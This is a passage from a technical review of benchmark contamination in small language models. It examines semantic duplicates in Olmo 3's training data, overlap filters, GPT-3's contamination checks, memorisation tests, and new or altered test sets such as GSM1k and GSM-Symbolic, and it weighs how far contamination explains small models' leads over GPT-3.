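The Hubble experiments fit this explanation only in part. Models with reworded MMLU questions in their pretraining data still couldn't answer the originals, although models that learned from reworded biographies could answer questions about the people in them. The models may have been too weak at multiple choice to use what they had learned from the MMLU questions. They had trained on 100 billion tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on that many scored 28% on MMLU, barely above guessing. Semantic duplicates probably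 help most when a model is already competent, which would make them a greater concern for today's small models than for those in most of these experiments.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger's team searched the training data of Olmo 3, which Ai2 publishes in full, for semantic duplicates of test questions. They also counted a more general problem as a duplicate if it had the same solution as a test question.

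The team searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining text, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used a model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test problem, they took closely matching texts from each of five datasets and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge whether they were duplicates. A stronger Gemini model then checked the flagged pairs.

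Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The team found none for MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles.

One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list into a single list. The official solution tracks unfinished lists in a stack, while the training text has a function that calls itself on each inner list. The two share almost no code, but anyone who understands either one can solve the problem.

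The team then tested the filters that developers use to remove test questions. The table shows the share of confirmed duplicates that each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's (50 matching characters) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's (13 matching words in a row) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All the tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

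These filters look for shared strings of text, and a semantic duplicate may not share any. A developer can therefore honestly report having removed the test questions from the training data and still leave in nearly all their semantic duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds because they searched only a sample of the pretraining text and the judge missed some duplicates. But in a check against 190 hand-labelled pairs, the first judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates. With 500 candidates for each problem, an error rate of 0.3% after the second check would be enough to flag over three quarters of the problems. For 28.4% of CodeForces problems, the single closest match was a duplicate, which is a more reliable figure than the 75.9% for CodeForces.

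The evidence of overlap is much stronger for MBPP, where about 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates. The overlap is also less surprising, because flattening a list is a routine task and any large collection of code will contain many ways to do it. A model that learns from them is learning to program, even if a test made up of such tasks can't measure how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

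### Shallow generalisation

To measure the effect on scores, the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark's questions, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on both halves and on a related benchmark. Shallow generalisation would raise the score on the unseen half but not on the related benchmark.

| Benchmark and training | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
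|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 (TrueDetective) |
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 (ARC-Challenge) |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates (reworded) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 (HumanEval) |
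| MBPP, exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by over 20 points and did equally well on both halves, so it had learned how to solve MuSR puzzles rather than recite answers. Training on non-duplicate texts with embeddings close to MuSR's barely changed its score, so a similar topic was not enough to produce the gain.

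The results were different for ZebraLogic and MBPP. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and training on more heavily altered ones lowered the score by over 8 points. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the ZebraLogic test set. On MBPP, exact duplicates helped mainly with the half of the questions the model had seen, while semantic duplicates helped about equally with both halves. Training on semantic duplicates also raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, which looks like a real improvement in programming.

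The team also tried to estimate the effect of semantic duplicates at a realistic rate. They had sampled close matches from the nearest 0.1% of the training texts. For MBPP, about 40% of these were duplicates, so roughly 4 in every 10,000 training texts duplicated any given problem. They applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 puzzles. They held out the other half of MuSR, as before. The table shows the resulting model's lead over one fine-tuned only on ordinary examples, after ten passes through the data.

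| Base model | Lead on seen puzzles | Lead on unseen puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

All these leads are statistically significant. On unseen puzzles, exact duplicates helped the two Qwen models about as much as semantic duplicates did. The Olmo result is the weakest. After five passes, the contaminated model had no lead on unseen puzzles, and part of its later lead came from the clean model getting worse.

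The paper calls this the natural rate of contamination, but the rate comes from elementary Python exercises. MuSR had no duplicates in the data the team searched, so its natural rate may be close to zero. Because every puzzle in the seen half had four duplicates, 5% of the fine-tuning data consisted of MuSR-style puzzles. These served as practice for the unseen half, much like the practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all their models. The experiment is good evidence that a modest amount of closely matched material can add ten points to a small model's score, but weaker evidence that this has happened to any particular benchmark.

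The related benchmarks are also imperfect, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%. The test may be too hard to show a modest gain in reasoning, though Qwen3 8B did improve on it slightly. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, so it is a poor measure of whether a model has become better at logic puzzles. The lack of transfer is therefore less certain than the gains on the benchmarks themselves.

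The paper concludes that benchmark gains are "confounded (and so partially shallow)" but rejects the view that they are illusory. It also suggests that some of the progress on reasoning benchmarks comes from an increase in semantic duplicates as training collections have grown. That is plausible for small models, which train on up to 120 times as much text as GPT-3 did, often including exercises written by larger models. But the team searched only Olmo 3's data, so this remains an unquantified hypothesis.

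## Detecting contamination from the data and from the model's behaviour

Spiesberger's team could search Olmo 3's training data because Ai2 publishes it. Most developers of small models release only the finished model, so outsiders must either trust the developer's own search or look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour. Searches of training data and tests of model behaviour have both found contamination, but they also miss a lot of it.

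### Searching for shared runs of words

The usual search looks for n-grams, runs of n words in a row that appear in both a test question and the training text. The plant question from earlier, "Which gas do green plants take from the air to make sugar?", has 12 words and therefore contains five runs of eight words. Suppose a quiz page in the training data asks "Which gas do green plants take from the air to produce glucose?" The first ten words match, which accounts for three of the five runs. Whether the question counts as contaminated now depends on the rule:

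| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any shared run of 8 words | 3 shared runs | Contaminated |
| A shared run of 13 words, or the whole question if it is shorter | None | Clean |
| More than 70% of the 8-word runs shared | 60% | Clean |
| More than 80% of the words inside a shared run | 83% | Contaminated |

Most people would say that this question had leaked, but two of the rules miss it because the last two words differ. None of the rules would catch "From which part of the air do leaves build glucose?" The filters that Spiesberger's team tested missed the great majority of such semantic duplicates. Shortening the run catches more copies but also flags questions that merely contain a common phrase.

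### GPT-3's clean test sets

OpenAI tried to keep the tests it used to evaluate GPT-3 out of the model's training data. Before training, Brown and colleagues searched for 13-word sequences that the training text shared with any test, and removed each one along with a 200-character window around it. They ignored sequences that matched more than ten documents, since most of these were stock phrases or legal boilerplate. But a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. The team discovered this only after training, and retraining would have cost too much.

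They estimated the damage instead. For each test they chose a run length between 8 and 13 words, depending on how long its questions were. They called a question dirty if it shared even one such run with the training data, and compared GPT-3's score on the whole test with its score on the clean questions. The difference between these scores depends on two things:

score on all − score on clean = share dirty × (score on dirty − score on clean)

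| Test | Share dirty | All | Dirty | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.5% | 79.3 | 86.2 | 79.2 |
| LAMBADA, fill-in-the-blank | 43% | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.0 |
| BoolQ | 60% | 76.0 | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| PIQA | 29% | 82.3 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
| Winograd (working out pronouns) | 60% | 88.6 | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| DROP | 93% | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 |

GPT-3 scored seven points higher on the HellaSwag questions flagged as possibly contaminated, but these were only 152 of the test's 10,042 questions, so they added 0.1 points to its overall score. LAMBADA had a lot of real contamination, but it barely affected GPT-3's score. This counts against the T0 team's suspicion that leaked passages explained GPT-3's lead on that test.

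PIQA is less clear. GPT-3 scored three points lower on the clean questions, but so did a version about one twenty-fifth the size, which had much less capacity to memorise. Brown and colleagues therefore suspected that the dirty questions were easier, but they couldn't prove it and marked the PIQA result with an asterisk. LLaMA 13B trailed GPT-3 on PIQA by only about a point, which is less than the three points that contamination might explain. Winograd also got an asterisk, because 132 of its 273 items were in the training data, though in a different format.

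Raw counts of dirty questions can be misleading. In DROP, nearly every question was dirty, and the score was seven points lower on the few clean ones. But every match the team inspected contained only the passage that the question was about, which the prompt supplies anyway. The score was probably lower because the clean questions differed from the rest in other ways.

The team dropped four Wikipedia-based tests of text prediction and the Children's Book Test because they were almost entirely in the training data, which left no reliable clean part to score. For text prediction, they used Penn Treebank instead, a collection old enough to have avoided contamination.

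So contamination probably did little to inflate GPT-3's scores on the older tests. The analysis doesn't cover MMLU, GSM8K or MATH, which came out later, and nobody has done a comparable check of GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU.

### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared several overlap measures on the same four LLaMA and three Pythia models, searching their training data for questions from 13 benchmarks. Like OpenAI, they subtracted the score on the clean part of the test from the score on the whole test. They called the difference the estimated performance gain.

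Three of their measures came from earlier work. The first, which Google used for its PaLM models, is the share of a question's n-grams that occur in the training data. The second is the share of the question's tokens that lie inside any run of text shared with the training data. The third, from Meta's Llama 2 report, is a variant of the second that allows a few mismatched tokens within a run. The team added a fourth, which counts only the longest shared run. A long word problem can match fragments of many unrelated pages, such as "a mosaic with chips of", and counting only the longest run keeps these matches from adding up.

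For each model and benchmark, they then chose the cutoff between clean and contaminated that gave the highest value of

z = estimated performance gain / standard error

The results depended heavily on the choice of measure. On GSM8K, MBPP and MATH, only the longest-run measure showed a significant gain for any model. The minimum run length also made a difference. On PIQA, 33.8% of the questions shared a run of at least 10 tokens with LLaMA's training data, and 67.9% shared a run of at least 8. LLaMA 65B did unusually well on the additional questions, so the 10-token minimum seems to have missed contamination that helped its score. Requiring a run to appear more than once in the training data had a similar effect.

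With the best measure for each test, the gains for LLaMA 65B were about 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), 18 on HumanEval, and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers have underestimated the effect of contamination.

The direction may well be right, but these figures are probably too high. On MMLU, the best cutoff for the LLaMA models was about 0.08, meaning that a single shared run had to cover only 8% of the question. An eight-token phrase is enough to exceed that in any question under 100 tokens long. Questions full of familiar phrases are likely to be about familiar subjects, and a model should do better on them even if it has never seen the questions themselves. Choosing the measure and cutoff that produce the clearest gap makes this worse, because it favours measures that pick out easy questions. The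 team acknowledges this risk and notes that the analysis shows only a correlation.

With cloze scoring on HellaSwag, any phrase from the correct ending that appears in the training text can make that ending more likely, even if the phrase comes from an unrelated page. The team doubts that all such matches should count as contamination.

At face value, a ten-point gain would account for about half of LLaMA 65B's 19.5-point lead over GPT-3 on MMLU. But nobody outside OpenAI can run the same search on GPT-3's training data, so outside researchers could correct only LLaMA's score.

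### What developers of small models report

Developers' reports are hard to compare because each uses a different rule for flagging contamination. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question. Meta's search for Llama 2 7B flagged 8 to 11% of the questions in HellaSwag, MMLU and MMLU's humanities section, and Singh and colleagues calculate from Meta's figures that contamination had an effect of 1 to 1.8 points on scores. The model's lead over GPT-3 on MMLU is about as large, at 1.4 points by Meta's figure and 1.9 by HELM's. With a looser cutoff, the flagged share rose to between 15 and 26%, and the effect on HellaSwag and the humanities section rose to between 2 and 3 points.

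A recent example comes from the carmaker Xpeng, which built a language model with 654 million parameters for robots and cars. It scores 55.7% on MMLU as a base model, almost 12 points above GPT-3. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, describe how they searched its 6.2 trillion tokens of pretraining text for shared five-word runs, giving rarer runs more weight. They combined the overlap of the question and of the answer in one score:

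contamination score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

They counted a question as contaminated if this score was at least 0.8 or the answer overlap alone was at least 0.5, and checked borderline cases by hand. They also searched the fine-tuning data for questions with similar meanings, using embeddings, a language model as judge and finally human inspection.

They report that removing the contaminated questions changed the post-trained model's scores by less than 2.5 points on most benchmarks. The score fell from 78.6% to 76.9% on GSM8K and rose from 45.0% to 47.3% on MBPP. On the other six benchmarks it changed by a point or less, including a rise of 0.6 points on MMLU-Redux.

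These changes are small next to a 12-point lead, but the report doesn't give the share of questions that the search flagged. A tiny difference under the formula used for GPT-3's tests can mean either that many leaked questions had little effect or that the search found hardly any. The search by meaning also left out the pretraining text. This is a serious gap for MBPP, since Spiesberger's team found semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data for every MBPP problem. If Xpeng's pretraining data is similar, the "clean" MBPP questions have duplicates there too.

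According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the Qwen team acknowledges possible contamination in its technical report on Qwen2.5-Math, because MATH's training and validation problems closely resemble each other. The model's training data isn't public, so measuring the extent of any contamination requires testing the model.

### Testing the order of the questions

Benchmark files list their questions in a fixed order, and a model that has trained on the file may have learned the order along with the questions. Oren and colleagues (2023) based a test on this idea in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the test checks whether the model finds the published order more probable than a random one. In its simplest form, such a test has three steps:

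1. Join the questions in their published order and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the tokens.
2. Shuffle the questions and do the same again, m times in all.
3. Count the shuffles that the model finds at least as probable as the published order, and call this number b.

The null hypothesis is that the model never saw the file. If that is true and the published order is arbitrary, the published order is just one more shuffle, equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme under the null hypothesis, is

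p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of 99 shuffled orders, p is 0.01. An uncontaminated model would produce this result one time in a hundred.

The main advantage of this test over overlap searches is that its false alarm rate is known. But testing each of 20 models on each of 10 benchmarks should still produce about two p-values at 0.01 or below without any contamination. The test also requires the order of the questions to be arbitrary. If a benchmark groups its questions by topic or puts the easy ones first, a model that has never seen it may also assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one.

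The test can't detect most of the leaks described in the previous section. A quiz page with a few MMLU questions doesn't preserve the order of the benchmark file, and neither does shuffled instruction data. Rewording the questions may also weaken the signal. The test checks only for training on the benchmark's own file, so a high p-value is weak evidence against any other kind of leak. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which anyone can get for an open model but a paid service may not provide.

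### Membership inference

Membership inference estimates whether a model was trained on a particular text from how well it predicts that text. The text's overall probability is a poor guide, because a model also predicts plain, common sentences well when it hasn't seen them. Min-K%, which Shi and colleagues published in 2023, therefore uses only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. An unseen sentence usually contains a few words the model predicts poorly, and a memorised one should contain fewer.

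For a ten-token sentence with K set at 20%, the method averages the log-probabilities of the two least likely tokens. If the model gave them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, the average is −3.45. If it gave them 0.3 and 0.4, the average is −1.06. The method classifies the sentence as training text if the average is above a threshold.

Choosing the threshold is difficult. A dull sentence that was never in the training data can score −1.06, while a sentence with an unusual name that appeared there once can score −3.45. Contamination is particularly hard to detect in small models trained on trillions of tokens, because a few copies of a question have little effect among so much other text. Singh and colleagues cite *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that methods which don't search the training data fail to detect contamination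 accurately. That seems fair for membership inference on single questions, but it is too sweeping for all such methods, because asking a model to recite the test has since produced much clearer results.

### Completing truncated problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, showed models the first part of a mathematics problem and counted how often their continuation matched the rest exactly. The table gives the percentages when the model saw the first 60% of each problem. LiveMathBench is a set of newer problems, here in its May 2025 version.

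| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 32.0 | 23.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B, post-trained | 5.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The MATH-500 results in the first column are very hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included MATH problems. Nobody can deduce the last 40% of a problem word for word from the first 60%, and the same models never did so on the newer problems. Even when given only the first 40% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 39.2% of the MATH-500 problems.

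Llama 3.1 8B may also be somewhat contaminated. Given the first 80% of each problem, it completed 17.8% of the problems in MATH-500 but only 5% of those in LiveMathBench. Its training data may have contained some of the MATH-500 problems, or their endings may just be easier to predict.

The team also checked whether the continuation contained the correct answer. After seeing 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 2.4%. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the gap suggests, because Llama answered only 1.6% correctly in the same set-up when it saw the whole problem. Llama's instruction-tuned version is a better control. It correctly answered 43.6% of the whole problems and 15.0% of the truncated ones, so a model can evidently guess some of the missing conditions or answers.

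Completion rates don't directly measure how much memorisation raised the score, but they allow a rough estimate. Qwen3 8B's base model scored 70.8% on MATH-500 in this study and could complete 32% of the problems. If it solved all of those purely from memory, it must still have solved 57% of the others. Counting the 48% it could complete from the longer prompt as memorised lowers that figure to 44%. GPT-3 scored 5.2% on the full MATH test. Qwen3 may also remember problems it can't recite, so 44% isn't a firm lower limit, but it would have to have memorised far more problems than it recited for memorisation to explain most of its lead.

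Completion tests can also give false positives when the missing part is easy to guess. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, hid either one word of an MMLU question or one wrong answer option and asked six large models to restore it. On average, this flagged 72.5% of 513 questions as memorised, while a web search for copied text flagged 13.8% of the same questions. They estimate the chance of guessing a hidden word at about 0.002%, which assumes that the model picks words at random from its vocabulary. But filling a gap from context is close to what language models learn to do in pretraining, so a correct guess is weak evidence of memorisation. The 13.8% isn't a reliable measure of leaks either, because a page on the web today may not be in any model's training data. Wu's test is much more convincing because it requires a long exact continuation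 and compares old problems with new ones.

### Gains from random rewards

Qwen's memorization of MATH-500 also matters for research on reasoning training, much of which uses Qwen2.5 models and this test. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), describes a reinforcement learning experiment in which rewarding answers at random raised a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards don't depend on whether an answer is correct, so they can't have taught the model which answers were right.

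Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and saw the same pattern. Random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B or even harmed it. Much of Qwen's gain may come from adapting to the prompt. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with the standard chat layout and 72.2% without it, a difference of 21.6 points that almost exactly matches the gain from random rewards.

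The team also suggests how random rewards could strengthen memorised answers. The training method limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability, in their example to within 20% of its old value. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally on average until it crosses a limit, after which the net push is back towards the old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, so it stays near where it started. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the only corrective push it can get is upwards. As a result, answers the model was already sure of become more likely.

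To test training without leaked problems, they generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on some of them. Because the answers were often long decimals, the reward depended on how close the model's answer was to the correct one. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily on unseen expressions. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these mostly disappeared at ten steps. The team concludes that contamination is the main reason random rewards seemed to work.

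This goes further than the evidence. The mechanism strengthens any answer the model is sure of, and a model can be sure of a step because it knows how to do it. Long-decimal arithmetic and competition problems also differ in ways other than leakage, and the reward differed too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers another explanation. In its experiment, a partly trained OLMo 2 model received random rewards for its responses to strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a math problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Random tokens contain no leaked problem for a model to recall, so the instruction itself seems to draw out behaviour that the updates can then reinforce. Gupta and Joshi list three rival explanations for the gains and consider the question open.

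The consequence for the comparison with GPT-3 is fairly narrow. A Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 after reasoning training is poor evidence of better reasoning unless the gain also appears on newer problems or in other models.

### What a negative result shows

A search that covers all the training data and finds no runs of text shared with the test is good evidence against exact copies. It doesn't rule out reworded questions, or indirect contamination from a larger teacher model that was trained on the test. If the search covered only part of the data, the rest may contain exact copies.

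Equal scores on clean and contaminated questions are harder to interpret. They can mean that the leaked questions gave the model no advantage, or that the supposedly clean questions had also leaked in different wording, which raised the model's scores on them and shrank the difference between the two groups.

A model's failure to recite a test is even weaker evidence that it never saw the test. Qwen3 8B's base model completed 32.0% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, but the post-trained version, which learned from the same pretraining text, completed only 5.8%. Someone who tested only the post-trained model might have concluded that it was uncontaminated. A few copies of a multiple-choice test in the training data can also help a model rank the right answer first without enabling it to write out the question.

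A negative result is most convincing when the same method has already found contamination in the same model on another test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of more than half of the MATH-500 problems but none of the LiveMathBench problems, which is good evidence that it hadn't memorised the latter. The same failure would be much weaker evidence for a model that never recites test problems.

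## Testing on new and altered questions

Searches for leaked questions miss reworded copies, and a model that can't recite a test may still have learned from it. Questions written after a model's training ended avoid both problems, because the model can't have memorised them. If a model's score on an older test comes partly from memory, it should score lower on new questions of equal difficulty. The most careful tests of this used grade-school mathematics. Small models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, and the better ones would still outscore GPT-3.

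### Memory and difficulty

Suppose a model has memorised a share m of an old test and can solve a share s of the questions it hasn't seen. Its score on the old test is

m + (1 − m) × s

Suppose a model has memorised a fraction m of a test and can solve a fraction s of unseen questions. It scores m + (1 − m) × s on that test and s on an equally hard new one, so the drop is m × (1 − s). For example, a model that has memorised a tenth of the test and can solve 60% of unseen questions scores 64% on the old test and 60% on the new one.

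But it is hard to make the new questions as difficult as the old ones. For example, an original question might be "A farmer packs 48 eggs into boxes of 6. How many boxes does he need?" A version with 50 eggs has the same wording and also takes one division, but it leaves a remainder, so the solver has to round 8.33 up to 9. A model could get the first version right and the second wrong without having memorised either. If differences like this mean that the model solves only 56% of the new questions, the drop doubles to eight points, and half of it is unrelated to memorisation. If the new questions are slightly easier and the model solves 64% of them, the drop disappears and the memorised tenth goes unnoticed.

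A model that can't have seen the old test helps to separate the effect of contamination from that of harder questions, because any drop in its score on the new test must come from difficulty or chance. GPT-3 would have been a good control for tests that came out after 2019, but OpenAI no longer offers it.

A small drop on new or altered questions is weak evidence that a very strong model had clean training data, because the same leak adds fewer points to a stronger model's score. For example, a model that had memorised a tenth of the test and could solve 95% of unseen questions would lose only half a point.

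### GSM1k

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. The answers to these problems tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, so the team removed another 170 problems to make the two sets more comparable, leaving 1,205.

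The team checked in three ways whether GSM1k matched GSM8K. In one, people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and tried to pick out the new one. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In another, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k. This suggests that the new problems are no harder, though a group of 14 is too small to detect a difference of a few percent.

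The last check used models that predate GSM8K, including GPT-2, and they scored about the same on both sets. This is weak evidence that the sets are equally hard, because the largest GPT-2 solved only 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k. A model that can solve almost nothing would show little difference even if one set were clearly harder.

A summary that Zhang, Da and colleagues published in May 2024 reports drops of up to 13 points, while the later version of the paper reports a maximum of 8. In both versions, the Phi and Mistral families most consistently did worse on the new problems. In the later version, Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, fell from 56.6% to 50.4%. Mistral 7B fell from 39.1% to 36.4%, but that 2.7-point drop could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference between the two tests is about two points. The evidence against Mistral comes more from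 the pattern across its models than from this one result.

Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, which solved 54.4% and has about 25 times as many parameters. A model with an inflated score can evidently also have considerable real skill at arithmetic problems.

Some of the drops depend heavily on the prompt. The standard prompt contained five solved problems from GSM8K's practice set. The team also tested the models with a prompt that used eight simpler problems from elsewhere and a different answer format. Llama 3 8B scored 5.4 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K with the first prompt, but only 1.3 points lower with the second. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored just 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt, and three points higher on the new problems. With the other prompt, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and more than six points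 lower on the new problems. The standard prompt had apparently hidden this drop because the model failed to answer in the expected form.

### Signs of memorisation

To find out whether leaked questions caused the drops, the team measured how well each model predicted the text of GSM8K's test set. They used the average log-probability per character:

(1 / c) × sum of log p(token | earlier tokens)

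where c is the number of characters. Like bits per byte, this measure is comparable across models. Models that found the test text more probable tended to lose more points on GSM1k, as one would expect if they had seen it before.

The relationship is modest. The later version reports a rank correlation of 0.36 (0.32 in the earlier summary), labelled r² in some places and a plain correlation in another. The paper's other statistics, including a p-value of 0.03, fit a plain correlation better. If it is a plain correlation, signs of memorisation account for only about 13% of the variation in how the models rank by their drops.

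Several models don't fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B with extra training in mathematics, lost 7.2 points although it assigned the test text a relatively low probability. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that its training passed on correct reasoning for GSM8K problems without including the problems themselves. The Llemma models did have a few GSM8K problems in their training data, but lost almost no points. The researchers conclude that leaks are only part of the explanation. Developers may also have collected training data that resembles GSM8K, or chosen which version of a model to release by its score on the test.

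### GSM1k and the lead over GPT-3

The GSM1k study doesn't include GPT-3, but GSM8K was itself a new test for GPT-3, whose training data ended in 2019, two years before GSM8K came out. It is therefore fair to compare GPT-3's score on GSM8K with a small model's score on GSM1k, provided that the two tests are equally hard.

The nearest available score for the original GPT-3 is roughly 33%, which it reached after OpenAI fine-tuned it on GSM8K's practice problems. Each small model's GSM1k score is its GSM8K score minus its drop, and the last column shows its remaining lead over GPT-3.

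| Model | GSM8K | Drop | GSM1k | Lead over GPT-3, old problems | Lead over GPT-3, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.1 | 2.5 | 11.6 | −19 | −21 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.1 | 2.7 | 36.4 | 6 | 3 |
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7 | 8.0 | 35.7 | 11 | 3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2 | 5.4 | 44.8 | 17 | 12 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.9 | 4.3 | 47.6 | 19 | 15 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 56.6 | 6.3 | 50.4 | 24 | 17 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 6.2 | 69.0 | 42 | 36 |

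(The first three columns are from Zhang, Da and colleagues, with the standard prompt. Phi-2's drop is off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

The drop removes just under a third of Llama 3 8B's lead over GPT-3. By the formula above, the model would drop 5.4 points if it had memorised about a tenth of GSM8K. Yi 6B Chat had the largest drop of any model in the study and loses most of its lead. Mistral 7B's remaining lead of three points is too small to rank it above GPT-3 with confidence.

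Qwen3 8B came out after the study. Its base model scored 89.8% on GSM8K in the Qwen Team's own test. It would have to lose 57 points on new problems to fall to GPT-3's level, which is seven times the largest drop the study found.

The choice of baseline affects the comparison with GPT-3 more than the drop does. The fine-tuned GPT-3 reached about 55% when a verifier chose among 100 attempts, which is higher than the 44.8% Llama 3 8B scored on new problems with a single attempt. But without fine-tuning, GPT-3 would probably have scored below 33%.

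The team kept GSM1k private to keep it out of training data, but promised to publish it by June 2025. Models trained since then may have seen the problems, so their GSM1k scores may no longer measure performance on new ones.

### Changed names and numbers

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates so that a program could replace the names and numbers. They set conditions on the numbers, such as divisibility, to keep the answers whole numbers. They made 50 variants from each template, producing 50 altered versions of the same 100-question test.

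They also made harder versions by adding one or two conditions to each problem, and another version by adding a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem with such a remark, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are smaller than average. Llama 3 8B subtracted those five from the total.

| Model | 100 original problems | Altered names and numbers | One added condition | Two added conditions | Irrelevant remark |
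|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.0 | 41.1 | 17.4 | 5.5 | 16.2 |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 57.4 | 35.5 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

The first two columns are the ones relevant to memorization. Phi-2 lost almost 12 points and Mistral 7B almost 7, while Llama 3 8B Instruct lost none, although it had lost six points on GSM1k. Most models scored close to their original level when the team changed only the names, but scores fell more when it changed the numbers. The team suggests contamination as one explanation, and argues more broadly that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

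None of these models' scores dropped as far as those of the models Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately contaminated, which fell to practically zero on MATH when the numbers in the questions changed. Mistral 7B kept 41 of its 48 points, so reciting whole solutions can explain only a small part of its score.

Lower scores on the harder versions are weak evidence of contamination, because an added condition makes a problem more difficult for anyone. The irrelevant remark exposes a real weakness, but school problems rarely contain useless information, so a model could learn to use every number it is given without memorising any test questions. The remark also lowered the scores of much stronger models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o falling from 94.9% to 63.1%.

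### Were the altered problems harder?

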